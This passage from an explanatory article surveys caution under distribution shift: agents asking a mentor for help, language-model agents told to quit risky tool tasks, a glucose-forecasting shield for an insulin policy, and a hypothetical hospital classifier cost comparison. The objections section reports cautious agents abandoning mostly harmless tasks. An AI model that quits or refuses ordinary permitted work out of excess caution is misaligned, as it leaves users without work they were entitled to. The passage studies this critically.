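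To find out how much better a rule could be, they trained two more on the test levels, which a developer could not normally do. Both far outperformed every other rule. The rule that used the raw image triggered requests for help in 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never otherwise. The rule that used only the agent's internal representation triggered them less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and mainly near ledges. This representation apparently didn't include the coin. During training, the agent had never needed to distinguish coins from the end of the level, so a rule that relied on this representation could not detect that the coin had moved.

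In later work that also used a maze game, Plaut and his co-authors found that a much simpler rule beat sophisticated detectors. The agent asked for help if it had worked on a level for a while without solving it. This rule suits games in which heading for the wrong place only wastes time, but it would be useless to a surgical robot whose first mistake does the harm.

### A theorem about asking for help

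Most theoretical guarantees for learning agents assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, which lets it try everything. Plaut, Zhu and Russell removed this assumption in a 2025 theorem. In each round, an action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over all $T$ rounds:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{no catastrophe in round } t)$$

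Small risks add up quickly when the probabilities of staying safe in each round are multiplied. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 rounds.

The agent can ask a mentor what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking in a fixed share of rounds forever. They also describe an algorithm that does better under two conditions. The mentor's way of acting has to be simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless, and what the agent learns in one situation has to carry over to similar ones. Under these conditions, as the number of rounds grows, the algorithm's safety approaches the mentor's and the share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero.

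The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor will also be careless. It also depends on a suitable measure of similarity. If an agent's internal representation leaves out the coin, a level with the coin in the middle looks much like one with the coin at the end, so the agent would not ask the mentor for help. In 2026, Liaw and Plaut proved a related result, under stronger assumptions, for an agent that has no mentor but has a fallback action known to be safe.

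### Letting language-model agents quit

A mentor is harder to find for a language-model agent that can send money or unlock doors. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler form of caution, letting the agent stop. In one example, a user asks for delivery access for Alice Smith. An agent that guesses which Alice Smith the user means may let a stranger into the house.

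The experimenters ran 12 models through 144 scenarios in ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model imitates the tools and their effects. All the requests were harmless in intent but left out something important, and the environment was designed to make failures more likely. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. They compared a standard prompt with one that mentioned the option of quitting and one that instructed the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information.

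Merely mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17 on average. The explicit instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, but the effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | +1.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | +0.97 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | +0.33 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.04 | +0.03 | 0% |

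The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open-weight configurations gained only about 0.15 in safety, and most became slightly more helpful. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03, partly because the average includes models that hardly ever quit.

Adding a paragraph to a prompt takes almost no effort, so the result is useful to anyone who runs such agents. But the experiment tested the agents on vague instructions, so it doesn't show that they can recognise a distribution shift. Because every scenario contained a risk, it also couldn't measure how often a cautious agent would needlessly abandon ordinary tasks.

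### Filtering an insulin policy's actions

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied a case where the shift is a change of patient. They built a simulator of people with diabetes in which a policy recommends insulin doses and meals. They trained policies with eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, for three forms of diabetes and treatment and three age groups. They trained each policy on one simulated patient and tested it on others.

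The main measure was the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Seven of the algorithms kept the training patient in this range 83% to 89% of the time. On unseen patients, the figure fell to 74% to 78%, and the algorithms' risk scores exceeded the limit Kwon and colleagues had set. The eighth algorithm did poorly on both, with 37% for the training patient and 39% for the others. Satisfying a safety limit in training was therefore weak evidence of safety for a different patient. Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop would remain after training on many patients.

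Kwon and colleagues then added a filter, which they call a shield, between the policy and the patient:

1. If glucose is below 60, block insulin and recommend fast-acting carbohydrates.
2. If it is at least 80, forecast glucose up to two hours ahead for the actions the policy considers most likely.
3. Make an action less probable if its forecast falls below 80 or rises too high.
4. Otherwise leave the policy alone.

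The forecasting model adapts to each patient by weighting several learned patterns of glucose change to fit that patient's recent readings. Because the shield uses data from the new environment, it also reduces the shift.

For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the shield raised time in range by 14.2 percentage points for one widely used algorithm and 13.5 for another, to 93% and 95%. The gains were smaller for type 1 patients, at 8.1 and 4.7 points. For type 2 patients without pumps, the shield helped three algorithms keep glucose in range slightly more often, but glucose fluctuated more. A cruder filter with fixed rules often did worse than no filter, because it corrected high glucose so strongly that glucose then fell too low, which triggered a recommendation to eat and started the cycle again.

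The shield comes with a theorem. If the forecast overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\alpha$, then an action whose forecast stays above $70 + \varepsilon$ keeps glucose above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Setting $\varepsilon = 10$ gives the threshold of 80. But the forecast has to be this reliable for the new patient, and a shift can make it less reliable. The shield as implemented is also less strict than the theorem requires, because it makes risky actions less likely without forbidding them and makes no forecasts while glucose is between 60 and 80. Even a 1% risk per decision becomes a 63% risk of at least one failure over 100 independent decisions. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong, and they did not test the shield on real patients.

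### Objections to caution

Supervisors are scarce. Suppose 10,000 agents each take one action a minute and ask for help with 1% of their actions. That makes 100 questions a minute. If each takes two minutes to answer, the company needs 200 people on duty at all times. Agents also have to do something while they wait, and a car on a motorway can't safely stop just anywhere. Plaut replies that a developer who can't provide at least partial supervision for an agent shouldn't use it where the stakes are high, though he acknowledges that commercial pressure may push the other way.

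Another objection is that the shift that misleads a model can mislead its detector too. Suppose a developer trains one Colored MNIST classifier on colour and another on shape, accepts an answer only when they agree, and refers the remaining images to a person. The accepted answers are right 94% of the time in training but only 25% of the time in the reversed environment, even though most images there are referred. Even a detector that is useless for single cases can be valuable for a whole site, because a developer who monitors the overall rate of disagreement would still notice the shift.

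A cautious agent can also quit tasks that are harmless. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 tasks are risky, and an agent quits 70% of the risky tasks and 10% of the rest. It quits 112 tasks, 98 of them harmless. Users who see this every day may switch the caution off. Stopping partway through a task can also do harm, for instance if an agent has cancelled a patient's old prescription but not yet ordered the new one.

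### A classifier at a new hospital

The best response depends on how much an error costs, what data the new site can provide and how quickly conditions change there. Suppose a hospital group moves a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays to a new site, where its error rate rises from 5% to 15%. These error rates are hypothetical. The example measures costs in units of one doctor's reading and assumes that the doctors make no mistakes.

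- Wider training adds scans from many other hospitals and lowers the error rate to 10%.
- Robust training lowers it to 14%. The assumed gain is small because specialised methods rarely beat ordinary training by much on benchmarks.
- For retraining, doctors label 500 scans from the site's archive, which lowers the error rate to 6% until conditions change. They then have to label another 500.
- For referral, the classifier passes the 20% of scans it is least sure about to a doctor. If its confidence is informative, these include half of its errors. If not, they include only 20% of them.

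The table gives the cost per 1,000 scans, leaving out the cost of developing the classifier before the move.

| Response | Errors | Doctors' readings | Total if an error costs 2 | Total if an error costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0 | 300 | 7,500 |
| Wider training | 100 | 0 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Robust training | 140 | 0 | 280 | 7,000 |
| Retraining, conditions last 1,000 scans | 60 | 500 | 620 | 3,500 |
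| Retraining, conditions last 10,000 scans | 60 | 50 | 170 | 3,050 |
| Referral, informative confidence | 75 | 200 | 350 | 3,950 |
| Referral, uninformative confidence | 120 | 200 | 440 | 6,200 |

When errors cost little, for example because a doctor will read every scan later that day anyway, referral costs more than it saves. Wider training is then the best choice unless conditions stay the same for more than 6,250 scans, in which case retraining is cheaper. When errors are expensive, retraining is better than both wider training and referral if conditions last for at least about 530 scans. At 100 scans a day, that is less than a week, compared with about two months when errors cost little.

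Retraining requires an archive that someone can label. A newly built hospital has none, and a new disease makes an existing one less useful. The group then has to rely on wider training, robust training and referral, which it can combine. If referral catches half the errors of the more widely trained classifier, the total when errors are expensive falls to 2,700, which is lower than the total for any single response in the table.

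Robust training looks weak here because the example assumes a typical shift. Suppose the classifier has learned to recognise a mark that one scanner prints on scans from the intensive-care ward. If the new site prints the same mark on healthy patients' scans, the error rate could be far above 15%. A developer who suspects this should remove the mark or train the model to ignore it before the move, whatever else the hospital does.

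Referral also produces labels. Doctors read 200 of every 1,000 scans, so the site would have 500 labelled scans after the first 2,500. The classifier was least confident about these scans, and a model retrained on them alone could do worse on ordinary ones. The hospital should therefore have doctors read a random sample of the scans that the classifier kept. The error rate among the kept scans would be about 9% if the classifier's confidence is informative and 15% if it isn't, and 400 readings are enough to distinguish these rates fairly reliably.
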